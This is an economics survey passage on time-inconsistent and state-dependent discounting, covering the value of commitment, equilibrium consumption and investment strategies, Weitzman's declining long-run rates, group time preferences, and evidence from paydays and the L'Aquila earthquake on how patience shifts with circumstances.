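Commitment can also work against saving. A household in a recession values 100 next year at 90.0 and 106 the year after at 85.9, a difference of 4.14 before rounding. There is a 40% chance that the economy will be expanding next year and the household will then choose to wait for the 106. The recession self would therefore pay up to 0.40 × 4.14 = 1.66 to guarantee the 100, four times what the expansion self would pay to guarantee waiting. Only the expansion self's contract fits the usual account of commitment, in which a patient self restrains an impatient one.

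Commitment is worth much more when assets are long-lived. In the earlier example, a field yields 1 unit a year and sells for 20. At the expansion's discount factor, keeping it for ever is worth 33.3, but a recession self values the whole future yield at only 10 and will sell. In equilibrium the field is therefore worth only 22.3 to the expansion self, who would give up about 11 units for a ban on selling. In the three-year logarithmic example, commitment is worth only 0.007% of the household's wealth. A government that starts and stops long projects as the economy changes is more like the field's owner than the household.

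### An investor who can trade at any moment

Pirvu and Zhang apply the same idea to an investor who can trade and consume continuously up to a final date T. A bank account pays interest at rate r, and a stock has an average return of r + μ and a volatility of σ. All three may depend on the state of the economy. If the investor holds an amount π in the stock and consumes at rate c, wealth X changes by

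dX = (rX + μπ − c) dt + σπ dW

where dW is the random shock to the stock price over the short interval dt. The investor discounts at the current rate, which is ρᵢ in state i.

Backward induction needs a next self, but in continuous time there is none. Pirvu and Zhang instead test a strategy with brief deviations. Let Θ be the value of following the strategy from now on, and Θ(ε) the value of doing something else for a short time ε before returning to it. The strategy is an equilibrium if, for every such deviation, in every state and at every level of wealth,

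lim inf [ Θ − Θ(ε) ] / ε ≥ 0 as ε approaches 0

The effect of any deviation vanishes as its length ε shrinks to zero, so the test divides by ε to measure the gain per unit of time. The test is slightly lenient, since a plan could pass even if a deviation gained ε². The state might change during the deviation, but the probability of this is proportional to ε and the effect on later wealth also shrinks, so the combined effect vanishes in the limit even after dividing by ε.

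To find the equilibrium, an investor in an expansion has to know how their recession self will value wealth at the recession's rate, because this determines what that self will do. But the expansion self judges the results at its own, lower rate. Pirvu and Zhang therefore use one function for each self's valuation of a strategy at its own rate and a second for the same strategy valued at the other state's rate. Equations link the two functions, so the investor has to solve for both at once.

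An earlier version of the work, *On Investment-Consumption with Regime-Switching* (Pirvu and Zhang, 2011), lacked the second function. Its equation for power utility discounted the future after a switch at the new state's rate. This is the Bellman equation for period-by-period discounting, so it describes a different investor, whose plans are consistent.

For the utility function c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where γ also measures risk aversion, the later version gives the equilibrium value of wealth x in state i as g(t, i) × x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). The investor then follows two rules:

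- Hold a share μ/(γσ²) of wealth in the stock.
- Consume a share g(t, i)^(−1/γ) of wealth per year.

The first rule does not include the discount rate. With an excess return of 10%, a volatility of 20% and γ = 5, the investor holds half of their wealth in the stock, whether patient or impatient. Pirvu and Zhang note that this matches the standard model with a constant rate. They conjecture that it would no longer hold if the reward for bearing risk also moved gradually back towards an average.

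The discount rate affects consumption through g. With logarithmic utility, the consumption share has an explicit formula:

ρᵢ / [ 1 − (1 − ρᵢ)·e^(−ρᵢ(T − t)) ]

With the rates in the running example, an investor with ten years to go consumes at a yearly rate of 10.7% of wealth in an expansion and 15.3% in a recession. The formula does not depend on interest rates or the chance of a change of state, for the same reason that the sophisticated household in the three-year example sticks to 0.344.

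### When a higher rate does not raise consumption

Pirvu and Zhang numerically compare the equilibrium strategy with the strategies of two committed investors, one for each discount rate. A naive investor switches between these two strategies whenever the state changes. On average, one state lasts six months and the other lasts eight months.

In the first experiment, the market is the same in both states, but the discount rate is 30% in one and 6% in the other. The equilibrium investor consumes a larger share of wealth in the impatient state. In the patient state, this investor consumes the same share as one committed to the 6% rate. Knowing that an impatient self will take over therefore hardly changes what the patient self consumes, as in the three-year example.

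In the second experiment, the discount rates are nearly equal, at 7% and 6%, but the interest rate is 1% in the first state and 9% in the second. The investor now consumes a larger share in the second state, despite being more patient there. This result shows that a higher discount rate does not always lead to higher consumption, although the 2011 version's conclusion that it does holds with logarithmic utility.

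A calculation with two dates shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose an investor with γ = 2 divides wealth between now and a year from now, using only the bank account. At a discount rate of 7% and an interest rate of 1%, the investor consumes 51.0% of wealth now. At a discount rate of 6% and an interest rate of 9%, the investor is more patient but consumes 51.9% now. Higher interest lets the investor reach the same future consumption with less saving, and when γ is above 1 this outweighs the greater reward for waiting. Anyone who infers patience from spending over the business cycle therefore has to allow for changes in returns.

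The sizes of the differences in these experiments are less certain than their direction, because the numerical results depend on the equation that Pirvu and Zhang print for the second function. The consumption term in that equation does not match their general formula.

### Preferences that reset as the state moves

Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo extend the theory from a few discount rates to any preference that resets as the state evolves. The decision-maker at time t, in state x, judges a strategy α by

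J(t, x, α) = E[ ∫ f(s, x, X(s), α(s)) ds + ξ(x, X(T)) ]

where the integral runs from t to T, X(s) is the state at a later date s, f is the payoff at that date and ξ is the final payoff. The current state x appears inside both payoffs as a fixed standard of judgement. A moment later, the new state replaces it.

With two states, Pirvu and Zhang need only two valuations. When the state can take a continuous range of values, each possible standard needs its own valuation. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo write 𝒥(t, x, y) for the value of the equilibrium strategy when the state is x and the person judging the strategy uses the standard of state y. For the self making the decision, y = x.

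They then prove an extended version of Bellman's principle. The value today is the highest expected sum of the payoffs up to some later date, the value the later self will calculate then, and a correction for the change in preferences between the two dates. The correction depends on how 𝒥 responds to small changes in y. If preferences never reset, the correction is zero and the extended principle reduces to the ordinary one.

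Earlier general results of this kind were mostly ways to check a guessed solution. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo also prove the converse, that any sufficiently smooth equilibrium must satisfy their equations. A researcher who finds all the solutions to these equations has therefore not missed any equilibrium of that type.

One example is a government that wants to keep public debt close to its current level. Adjusting taxes and spending is costly, and so is a final debt level far from the target. Each new administration takes the debt it inherits as its target. A naive government plans as though its successors would keep today's target, while a sophisticated one anticipates the change. The naive government makes larger adjustments at first. Judged by the first administration's objective, the sophisticated strategy costs less for every positive penalty on missing the target, and the difference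 grows with the penalty.

The problem can arise without discounting, as the example shows. The theory also covers current-rate discounting if the rate varies smoothly with a continuous index of economic conditions and the state includes time as a variable. It does not directly cover an economy that jumps between expansion and recession, because the model's state changes continuously.

### Existence and multiple equilibria

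The equations that describe an equilibrium may have no solution. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo prove that their system has exactly one, but the proof requires the system's terms to respond to changes in the unknown functions at a bounded rate. Their debt example violates this condition. They construct an equilibrium for it directly but cannot rule out others, and they leave a broader theorem as an open problem.

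Proving that an equilibrium exists can take a lot of work even with two states, as Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *Equilibrium Singular Dividend Control with Regime Switching and Bankruptcy under Non-Exponential Discounting*. In their model, a firm whose profits depend on the state of the economy decides when to pay dividends. It discounts using a fixed average of two exponential curves, one for each of two groups of shareholders, so the inconsistency comes from the length of the delay and not from the state.

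Chen and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the firm pays out all cash above a certain level, which differs between the two states. They reduce the problem to four linked differential equations and two conditions at the payout levels, and prove that at least one pair of levels satisfies them all. The theorem they use does not rule out several such pairs. They then have to check separately that no self would gain by deviating at any cash level in either state.

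Even the definition of an equilibrium is unsettled for some problems. Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, study stopping decisions, such as when to sell an asset. Backward induction always works with finitely many dates. With infinitely many, there may be no last self to start from, and researchers have proposed several definitions. One approach divides time into ever shorter steps and takes the limit of the backward-induction solutions, but nobody knows whether the limit depends on the choice of steps.

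Jin and Yang propose a definition that applies to any set of dates. They call a stopping time approachable if, at every earlier moment, waiting until that time or some moment before it is at least as good as stopping at once. There are usually many such times, and stopping immediately is always one of them. They prove that there is always a latest one and take it as the solution.

A longer horizon can make a person stop sooner under backward induction, but never under Jin and Yang's definition. The two methods sometimes disagree even with finitely many dates, because backward induction compares stopping now only with what the next self will actually do, while their definition also considers the other stopping times in between. For some problems, what a sophisticated person would do therefore depends on the definition as well as on the person's discount rates.

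## Discount rates by horizon when the future state is unknown

A household that expects its state to change, or that has yet to learn its discount factor, applies a different yearly rate to a payoff two years away than to one thirty years away. If the household keeps moving between two states, the rate for distant payoffs settles between the rates of those states. If a single draw fixes the discount factor permanently, the rate keeps falling as the horizon lengthens, towards the rate of the most patient state, however unlikely that state is.

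### The average yearly rate

Let D(n) be today's weight on one sure unit of utility n years ahead. The average yearly rate r(n) is the constant rate that would give the same weight:

(1 + r(n))⁻ⁿ = D(n), so r(n) = D(n)^(−1/n) − 1

Under period-by-period discounting, the household in an expansion gives a payoff two years ahead a weight of 0.931, so its average annual rate is 1/√0.931 − 1 = 3.7%. In a recession, the weight is 0.835 and the rate is 9.4%. The last column of the table is for a household that draws its discount factor once, with the long-run probabilities of the two states.

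| Years ahead | Switching states, from expansion | Switching states, from recession | Drawn once, before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 11.1% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Limit | 5.1% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

The switching household's weights are exactly D(n) = 1.034 × 0.952ⁿ − 0.034 × 0.413ⁿ from an expansion and D(n) = 0.904 × 0.952ⁿ + 0.096 × 0.413ⁿ from a recession, where 0.952 and 0.413 are the two eigenvalues from the spectral radius test. The 0.413ⁿ term soon becomes negligible, and from then on the weight falls by the same proportion every year from either starting point. The limiting discount rate is therefore 1/0.952 − 1, or 5.1%.

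Even at long horizons, the household gives a payoff about 14% more weight if the economy is in an expansion today than if it is in a recession (1.034/0.904 ≈ 1.14). For a payoff a hundred years away, this gap changes the annual discount rate by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

The two curves meet because the household can move from either state to the other. Suppose instead that recessions were permanent and that an expansion continued each year with probability 0.95. The long-run rate would be 11.1% from a recession but 8.5% from an expansion, because the contribution of paths on which the expansion continues shrinks more slowly, by a factor of 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215 a year. Calculating the rate from long-run frequencies would miss the 8.5% rate, because in the long run the economy is always in recession. Stachurski and Zhang give the same warning about Christiano, Eichenbaum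 and Rebelo's model of government spending, in which the patient episode also ends permanently.

### Why one curve levels off and the other keeps falling

For a once-drawn factor, let pᵢ be the probability of the factor δᵢ. The weight on year t is D(t) = Σ pᵢδᵢᵗ, and the factor that discounts year t + 1 back to year t is

D(t + 1)/D(t) = Σ wᵢ(t) × δᵢ, where wᵢ(t) = pᵢδᵢᵗ / Σ pⱼδⱼᵗ

This is an average of the possible factors, but the shares wᵢ(t) change with the horizon. The patient state's share is 0.727 at the start, 0.849 at ten years and 0.962 at thirty. The discounted value of payoffs shrinks faster in the impatient state, so eventually almost all the value comes from the patient state, and the household discounts each distant year relative to the one before it at close to 3.1%.

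When the state can switch, the path on which the household is patient every year also loses probability. Its contribution is multiplied by 0.85 × 0.97 = 0.8245 each year, while the average over all paths is multiplied by 0.952, so this path makes up a shrinking share of that average.

Not knowing today's state makes the curve fall much only if states last a long time. If the switching household did not know whether it was in an expansion or a recession, its average rate would start at 5.2%, like that of the household awaiting its draw, but would fall only to a limit of 5.1%. If expansions and recessions both lasted ten times as long on average, the limit would be 4.1%, and if they lasted a hundred times as long, it would be 3.2%.

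### Averaging makes people more patient about later delays

Diminishing impatience means that the ratio D(t)/D(t + 1) falls as t rises, so a further year's delay matters less the later it comes. Pennesi proves that a once-drawn factor produces diminishing impatience exactly when at least two different factors have positive probability. With two factors a and b, and probabilities p and 1 − p, multiplying out gives

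D(t) × D(t + 2) − D(t + 1)² = p(1 − p) × (ab)ᵗ × (a − b)²

The right-hand side is positive whenever a and b are positive and differ. Dividing by D(t + 1) × D(t + 2) shows that D(t)/D(t + 1) exceeds D(t + 1)/D(t + 2). With more than two factors, the right-hand side is the sum of such terms over all pairs of factors. If one of two factors is zero, as for the patient awaiting an operation, the right-hand side is positive only at t = 0. The extra impatience then applies only to the first delay, so that patient's weights are quasi-hyperbolic.

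Pennesi illustrates the result with the person waiting to hear about a permanent job. The chance of an offer is one half, and the person's discount factor will be 0.99 a day with an offer and 0.3 a day without one. Before the news arrives, the person can choose between a payment worth 4 units of utility now and one worth 7 in a week.

The average weight on a payoff in a week is 0.5 × (0.99⁷ + 0.3⁷) = 0.466. The later payment is worth 7 × 0.466 = 3.26, so the person takes the 4 immediately. If both payments are delayed by a week, the earlier one is worth 4 × 0.466 = 1.86. The average weight at two weeks is 0.434, so the later one is worth 7 × 0.434 = 3.04, and the person prefers to wait.

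The reversal comes entirely from not yet knowing whether the offer is coming, though an observer might blame weak self-control. A person who knew the offer was coming would wait for the 7 in both cases, and one who knew it was not would take the 4 in both. The reversal requires extreme numbers, however: the discount factor after bad news must be below about 0.80 a day. With yearly factors of 0.97 and 0.90, the household awaiting its draw takes 100 now over 104 in a year, and would prefer the 104 only if the same choice were at least 14 years away. Uncertainty about patience on the scale of the running example therefore cannot explain reversals over days or weeks.

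Such reversals are common in experiments. Pennesi cites an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma in which 82% of participants chose 100 now over 110 in four weeks, but 63% chose 110 in thirty weeks over 100 in twenty-six. When each payment had only a 90% chance of arriving, the share who chose the immediate payment fell to 54%, and at a 50% chance it fell to 39%. This fits the idea that people treat the present as certain and the future as uncertain, but it is weaker support for Pennesi's model because the experimenters' lotteries were unrelated to the participants' patience.

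Diminishing impatience also depends on taking a plain average across states. Pennesi considers a person who instead averages the logarithm of a plan's value in each state. The value of a single payoff is ln u + t × (average of ln δ), so each additional year of delay has the same effect. Under this rule, the household has a discount rate of 5.2% at every horizon, even though it is as uncertain about the discount factor as before.

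### Partial news about one's own patience

A household that learns its discount factor exactly keeps to its contingent plan, but it may depart from that plan when news rules out only some of the possible states. Under Bayesian updating, the usual way to handle such news, the household assigns zero probability to the excluded states and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion.

Pennesi's counterexample has three equally likely states, with discount factors of 10/12, 0 and 9/10. Next year the person will learn whether the third state has occurred. If it has not, they will choose between 1 unit immediately and 1.2 units a year later.

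Viewed from today, the first state contributes 1/3 × 10/12 = 0.278 to the value of the earlier payment and 1/3 × (10/12)² × 1.2 = 0.278 to the value of the later one. The second state contributes nothing to either, because its discount factor is zero and both payments lie in the future. The person is therefore indifferent between the two payments.

Next year, the news rules out the third state, and Bayesian updating gives each of the other two a probability of 1/2. The earlier payment is now immediate, so it is worth 1 in both states. The later payment is worth 1/2 × 10/12 × 1.2 = 0.5. The person now strongly prefers the earlier payment, although they had allowed for this news.

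The cause is how the first year is discounted. Today's calculation weights the value of next year's options in state ω by p(ω) × δ(ω), while next year's calculation weights it by p(ω) alone. Under period-by-period discounting, dropping the first-year factor does not change the ranking of options, because the same factor multiplies every continuation of a history. Here the factor differs between two states that the person still cannot tell apart next year, so dropping it can change the ranking.

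Consistency returns if the person also multiplies each probability by the state's discount factor:

new p(ω) = p(ω)δ(ω) / Σ p(ω′)δ(ω′)

The sum includes only the states that remain possible. In the counterexample, the first state now has probability 1 and the second has probability 0. The later payment is worth 10/12 × 1.2 = 1, so the person is again indifferent.

### Is the reweighting a belief?

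Taken literally, the rule requires the household awaiting its draw to change its beliefs without evidence. If it heard nothing for ten years, it would have to raise its probability of being patient from 0.727 to 0.849, and after thirty years to 0.962. A preference for earlier utility is not evidence about which state is true, so it can't justify the change. These probabilities are the shares wᵢ(t) from the formula for the yearly factor. (Pennesi's commentary describes the more patient factors as losing weight, but they gain weight in the formula.)

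The rule is a sound belief in one case, when the discount factors are yearly chances of survival and the person does not know their own risk of death. People with a low risk are more likely to be alive after ten years, so survival is evidence of a low risk. Bayesian updating then multiplies each state's probability by the chance of surviving in that state, as the rule requires. Pennesi credits Sozou, Azfar and Halevy with models of this kind, in which plans are consistent despite diminishing impatience.

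The same reasoning applies when discounting reflects both pure time preference and a risk of death, provided only the risk differs between states. The impatient state's 0.90 could again combine a pure factor of 0.97 with a risk of death, while the patient state has the same pure factor and no risk. The common 0.97 cancels in the formula, leaving only the evidence from survival. If people in the impatient state instead care less about the future, there is no comparable justification for the change.

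Outside that case, the rule makes more sense as a commitment than as a belief. The person keeps judging every plan by the weights that each state's later utilities had in year 0, even though some of those years have passed. This keeps the plan intact but gives year 0 a special status. A person who wants to use probabilities that match their beliefs and to reassess their plans afresh each year has to accept that they will abandon some plans.

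### Weitzman's argument for declining long-run rates

The best-known use of this averaging concerns public projects. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers the return on capital centuries from now, which depends on technology, growth and the environment as well as on impatience. He supposes that one of several scenarios will come true, each with its own long-run rate, and calculates the present value of a sure payoff in the distant future by averaging the discount factors across scenarios, not the rates.

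In Weitzman's continuous-time version, the rate at date t is R(t) = Σ wⱼ(t) × rⱼ, with the same kind of shifting shares as before. If each scenario has a constant rate, R changes at the speed

dR/dt = −Σ wⱼ(t) × (rⱼ − R(t))²

The sum is the variance of the rates under the current shares. The rate therefore falls as long as more than one scenario has a significant share, and it falls fastest when this variance is largest. Relative to the share of the scenario with the lowest rate, r₁, the share of any other scenario j shrinks like e^(−(rⱼ − r₁)t). The discount rate therefore approaches r₁ as t grows, even if that scenario has a very low probability.

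The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives an example with ten equally likely discount rates, from 1% to 10%. The rate for discounting from one year to the previous year is 4.73% at year 10, 2.54% at year 50, 1.61% at year 100 and 1.01% at year 500. The average yearly rate over the first 100 years is 2.9%. A payoff of 100 in 100 years is therefore worth 5.9 today, compared with 0.47 at the mean rate of 5.5%. The 1% scenario has a probability of one tenth but accounts for 62% of the 5.9.

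Weitzman later replaced the list of scenarios with a gamma distribution, a curve over positive rates that can be bell-like or steadily declining. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) explains that the effective rate then starts at the expected rate and falls toward zero. If the rates have mean m and variance v, the effective rate at date t is m/(1 + tv/m). With a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%, it falls to 1.2% after a century. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the weight on year t is exactly 1/(1 + mt), the hyperbolic formula. *Why wait?* (2026) describes the same calculation in biology and psychology, where researchers derive hyperbolic discounting from uncertain hazards.

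The lowest rate dominates at long horizons because the ratio between two exponential curves grows without limit. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) shows that for hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + ht) with different possible values of h, the long-run value of h is instead the harmonic mean of those values. If 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, for example, the long-run value is 0.167 rather than 0.1, because the less patient curve still affects the average.

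Weitzman's conclusion also requires the scenarios to last, so it does not carry over to a discount factor that follows the business cycle. He defends the assumption by pointing out that even if rates return to a mean, nobody knows that mean exactly, and this uncertainty does not go away. He concedes that if rates revert very slowly, his result holds for "far-distant" centuries but fails for still more distant millennia. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) applies the argument to two centuries of American interest rates and also finds that persistent uncertainty lowers long-run rates. The degree of persistence matters a great deal, but historical data do not distinguish a model in which rates wander freely from one in which they return to a mean.

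A more basic objection, noted by the OECD, is that a project can pass Weitzman's test without clearly raising any well-defined measure of welfare, except under stringent conditions. Gollier (2016) shows in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that no social preference of the discounted expected utility type supports the test in general. One difficulty is that people may be poor in the scenarios with low returns, which would make an extra unit worth more to them. Weitzman sets this aside by assuming that the project's uncertainty is unrelated to the state of the world. The objection does not apply to Pennesi's household because it averages weights on utility rather than money.

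### Groups whose members differ in patience

The same formula describes a group if shares of influence replace the probabilities. If two people with discount factors of 0.97 and 0.90 have equal influence, and the group adds up their discounted utilities, its weight on year t is 0.5 × 0.97ᵗ + 0.5 × 0.90ᵗ. Each member discounts exponentially, but the group shows diminishing impatience, with a discount rate that falls at longer horizons toward that of the more patient member.

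Jackson and Yariv concluded that any such group must be time-inconsistent unless one member dictates its choices. In their laboratory study, participants chose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. They chose between 105 now and 160 a period later, and between the same amounts with both payments delayed by one period. If half a group has a factor of 0.9 and half a factor of 0.3, the later payment in the first choice is worth an average of 160 × 0.6 = 96, which is less than 105. In the second choice, the 160 is worth 72, which is more than the 63 that the 105 is worth. Almost all participants violated stationarity in their choices.

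Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that the experiment did not test consistency, because participants never returned after the first period to choose again between the remaining payments. Jackson and Yariv's theoretical result also assumes time invariance, meaning here that each member's influence is the same at every decision date. Millner and Heal prove that without this assumption, the group is consistent if and only if each member's influence is multiplied every year by that member's own discount factor and all the influences are then rescaled to sum to one.

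This is Pennesi's reweighting rule, but the weights measure influence rather than belief, so the group can change them without new evidence. It still needs a reason to let its impatient members lose influence. Millner and Heal offer one by showing that the changing weights are equivalent to a fixed weight on each member's lifetime utility, counted from the start. Impatient members have less say later because the group has already counted what they enjoyed earlier.

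Millner and Heal give the example of twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at sixty, which a planner divides equally between them. Suppose that the twins have annual discount factors of 0.90 and 0.97 and logarithmic utility, earn no interest and plan as if they will live forever. After ten years Ada has 35% of her share left and Bertha has 74%. A time-invariant planner returning then would treat the sisters as having equal claims and transfer money from Bertha to Ada, while a time-consistent planner would leave their holdings unchanged. Millner and Heal expect that most people would side with the time-consistent planner, since Ada has already had the benefit of her spending.

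Evidence from real households supports this. Millner and Heal cite a study by Adams and colleagues that strongly rejects a model in which all members of a household share one discount factor, but finds considerable support for one in which members' influence changes over time. Adams and colleagues interpret this as inconsistency, but under Millner and Heal's definitions, a consistent household whose members differ would behave this way.

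The case for consistency is weaker when the group is replaced. If a nation finds oil that will last for generations, each generation will probably weigh its own members' views afresh, with no reason to reduce the influence of its impatient members. Time invariance is then the more realistic assumption, and later generations will depart from earlier plans. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, model this as a game between successive committees, each of which controls only current consumption. If everyone has the same logarithmic utility, the committees together behave like one person whose discount rate is the weighted harmonic mean of the members' rates. For equally influential members with rates of 3.1% and 11.1%, this constant rate is 4.8%, well above the rate the committee would like to apply to the distant future.

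Feng and Ke, whose work Millner and Heal review, avoid the conflict by giving future generations a say in today's decision. Their planner respects unanimous agreement only if it includes all future generations as well as the present one. Each later generation adds its own weight to the years it lives through, which gives the planner enough freedom to combine everyone's preferences into a single constant discount rate. The planner can then be both time-consistent and time-invariant, but only because future generations are included.

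## Evidence that patience changes with economic conditions

The running example assumes that people become less patient in a recession. This is hard to test because nobody can observe β directly. Researchers usually ask people to choose between some money now and more money later, but a person who is short of cash will take the money now even if their patience has not changed. Recessions leave many people short of cash, so more of them would take the money now whether or not β fell.

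### What choices over money measure

When people have easy access to credit, their choices in an experiment may reveal nothing about their patience, as Dean and Sautmann show in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* (2020). Suppose a person earns 3 units in each of two periods, has logarithmic utility and can borrow or save without interest. With a discount factor of 1, they consume 3 units in each period. With a discount factor of 1/2, they borrow and consume 4 now and 2 later. In both cases an extra unit now is worth as much to them as an extra unit later, so they give the same answers in an experiment, and those answers reflect only the interest rate of zero.

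A person who can neither borrow nor save consumes whatever they earn, so their answers depend on both β and how this period's income compares with the next period's. Most people can borrow, but at a cost that rises with the amount. Their answers reflect the cost of borrowing a little more, which goes up when income falls or an unexpected bill arrives.

Dean and Sautmann tested this in Bamako, Mali, in 2012. In three consecutive weeks, they asked the heads of 1,013 poor households to choose between 300 CFA francs (about $0.60) in a week and various amounts from 50 to 400 francs immediately. On average, the answers implied that one franc today was worth about 4.7 francs next week. If this reflected only discounting, the weekly discount factor would be about 0.21, and a payoff two months away would be practically worthless.

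The answers also changed with each household's finances. An extra $100 of income from sources largely outside the household's control, such as rent or the repayment of a loan, lowered the figure of 4.7 by about 0.4. A theft, an illness or a similar mishap raised it by almost 0.3. Households were more willing to wait when they had more savings. A repaid loan is unlikely to change anyone's pure time preference within a week, so limited credit is the better explanation. But the households chose only between sums of money, so the data do not rule out a change in β as well.

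### Money and work before payday

A shortage of cash makes a dollar today more valuable, but it does not make an hour of work today more unpleasant. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, used this difference to separate shortage from impatience. They surveyed Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less, randomly assigning each person to receive the survey shortly before or after payday. In the study that measured patience, which had about 1,060 participants, the typical balance in checking and savings accounts was 31% lower before payday.

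Participants divided $500 between an earlier payment and a later one that earned interest. When the earlier payment moved from four weeks away to the same day, the before-payday group put about $5 more into it and the after-payday group about $5 less. The before-payday group therefore looked more biased towards the present, but it did not have a higher discount rate in general. Carvalho and colleagues could rule out a yearly rate more than about one percentage point above the after-payday group's.

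The same people chose between answering a short survey within 5 days and a 30-minute survey within 35 days. They then made the same choice with both deadlines moved back 85 days. Both groups were more eager to put off work when the earlier deadline was close, and they did not differ in this. If a shortage of money had made people less patient, the before-payday group should have put off more work than the other group too.

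Among people without a credit card, the bias towards immediate money was larger before payday than after. Among cardholders, the gap was half as large and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two gaps could also have been due to chance, so this comparison is weak support for the same conclusion.

The payday study shows that a shortage of money can produce behavior that looks like impatience, but it doesn't show how prolonged hardship affects β. A shortage before payday lasts days and ends on a known date, while a recession in the running example lasts two and a half years on average and ends unpredictably. Carvalho and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to a permanent loss of income.

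### Spending after the L'Aquila earthquake

Households will say in a survey that they prefer money sooner both when they become less patient and when they lose income. Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026), in *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, use consumption to tell these two explanations apart. A household that becomes less patient wants to spend more now, while one that loses income will spend less, or at best keep its spending steady by saving less.

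| What has changed | Stated patience | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| β has fallen | Falls | Rises |
| Income has fallen | Falls | Falls or stays the same |

A fall in stated patience together with a rise in consumption therefore suggests that β has fallen. The test does not assume an exact shape for the utility function, but it works only for households that can afford to spend more. So Molnar and colleagues exclude the roughly 28% of households with very little liquid wealth from their consumption estimates.

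They applied the test to the earthquake that struck L'Aquila in central Italy on 6 April 2009, killing 309 people. The Bank of Italy surveys about 8,000 households every two years and interviews half of them again in the next round. In two rounds before the earthquake and two after it, interviewers asked people to imagine that they had won a year's household income in a lottery, payable in a year, and to say what share of it they would give up to receive the rest immediately.

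A household whose home has collapsed needs money immediately, so Molnar and colleagues studied households in municipalities where people felt the earthquake but there was no structural damage. These municipalities also received no reconstruction aid. The study compared these households with two groups that felt no shaking. One group lived elsewhere in Italy. The other lived within 125 kilometres of the epicentre but felt nothing because the local geology carried the seismic waves unevenly. Incomes in this nearby group followed a similar path to those in the shaken group, so a regional slump should have affected both alike.

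In the shaken municipalities, the average stated discount factor fell from about 92% by about 5.5 percentage points relative to the rest of Italy, and by about 6 points relative to the nearby group. The fall was more than twice as large in damaged municipalities, as one would expect if financial need also affects the answers.

Adjusted for a fall in the shaken households' incomes, spending on nondurable goods rose by about €2,100 a year, or 11%, among those with enough liquid wealth. An average Italian household cuts its spending by a similar amount in the first year of unemployment. Without the income adjustment, the rise was about €1,400, or 7%, which still passes the sign test.

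The rise in consumption is much less certain than the fall in stated patience. Because few municipalities felt the shaking, Molnar and colleagues checked how often they would find equally large effects if they labeled municipalities "shaken" at random. This happened in 1% of cases for stated patience and in 41% for consumption measured against the nearby group. The sign test depends on both changes, so its result is no more certain than the rise in consumption.

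Stated patience was still low in the 2011 and 2013 interviews. Saving remained lower for seven years, although by then the rise in consumption was no longer statistically clear. Before the earthquake, the shaken households ranked on average at about the 57th percentile of liquid wealth in Italy, and by a rough calculation they had dropped to about the 54th by 2014–2016. Only 17 of them were still in the survey when the patience question was repeated in the 2020 round. Their answers suggest a similar loss of patience, but 17 households are too few for a firm conclusion.

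### Other explanations for the Italian results

Correcting the stated discount factors for greater risk aversion, which can make people appear impatient in surveys, makes their fall smaller but does not remove it. Risk aversion rose in the shaken municipalities but returned to its earlier level within two survey rounds, while saving stayed low for much longer. People who are more averse to risk should also save more.

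People who expect to die sooner also have less reason to save. For this to explain the whole fall in stated patience, a 40-year-old's remaining life expectancy would have to drop from 42 years to 21. Molnar and colleagues reasonably reject such a large drop, but fear of an early death could still explain part of the fall in patience.

Fear of another earthquake does not seem to be the cause either, because people did not buy more disaster insurance. Rents, renovations and sheltering relatives also do not explain the spending. Molnar and colleagues favour psychological stress as the explanation. Stated patience fell most among people over 70 and those already in poor health, the groups in which medical researchers had found more disturbed sleep and more prescriptions for antidepressants. Self-reported health among people exposed to the earthquake also worsened by about as much as it normally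 does over ten years of ageing. But the survey did not measure stress itself, and Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and preferences are hard to separate.

### How long households expected the change to last

The sign test gives the direction of a change in β but not its size. To interpret the size, we need to know how long households expected the change to last. Molnar and colleagues assume that every change in patience is a surprise and that people expect their new discount factor to remain constant. This assumption is close to current-rate discounting.

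The assumption greatly affects the predicted rise in consumption. Suppose a household has logarithmic utility and can freely spend its future earnings. If its discount factor fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and it expected the change to be permanent, its consumption would rise from 8% to 13% of its total wealth, an increase of more than 60%. If it discounted period by period and expected the lower factor to last only two years, its consumption would rise by about 10%.

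An 11% rise is therefore consistent with either a five-point fall that people expect to be short or a permanent fall of about one point. It could also be consistent with a larger permanent fall if households cannot borrow against their future wages. Consumption rises in all these cases, so the sign test is valid under either form of discounting but cannot identify which form these households use.

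### Disaster studies that disagree

Evidence from other disasters is mixed. Voors and colleagues, cited by Molnar and colleagues, found that people exposed to the civil war in Burundi discounted the future more heavily. Callen (2015), in *Catastrophes and time preference*, found that wage workers in Sri Lanka who were exposed to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami were more patient, but Cassar and colleagues found that the same tsunami made people in Thailand less patient.

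Wars and tsunamis destroy incomes and property, which could explain the results from Burundi and Thailand without any change in β. This can't explain the Sri Lankan result, because a shortage of money should have made the workers look less patient. Callen also tested whether the result came from migration, differences between people the tsunami reached and people it didn't, or changed economic conditions, and concluded that time preference itself had changed. If that is right, a disaster can move β either way, and the Italian result does not establish that bad times generally reduce patience.

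### Recessions, unemployment and lost income

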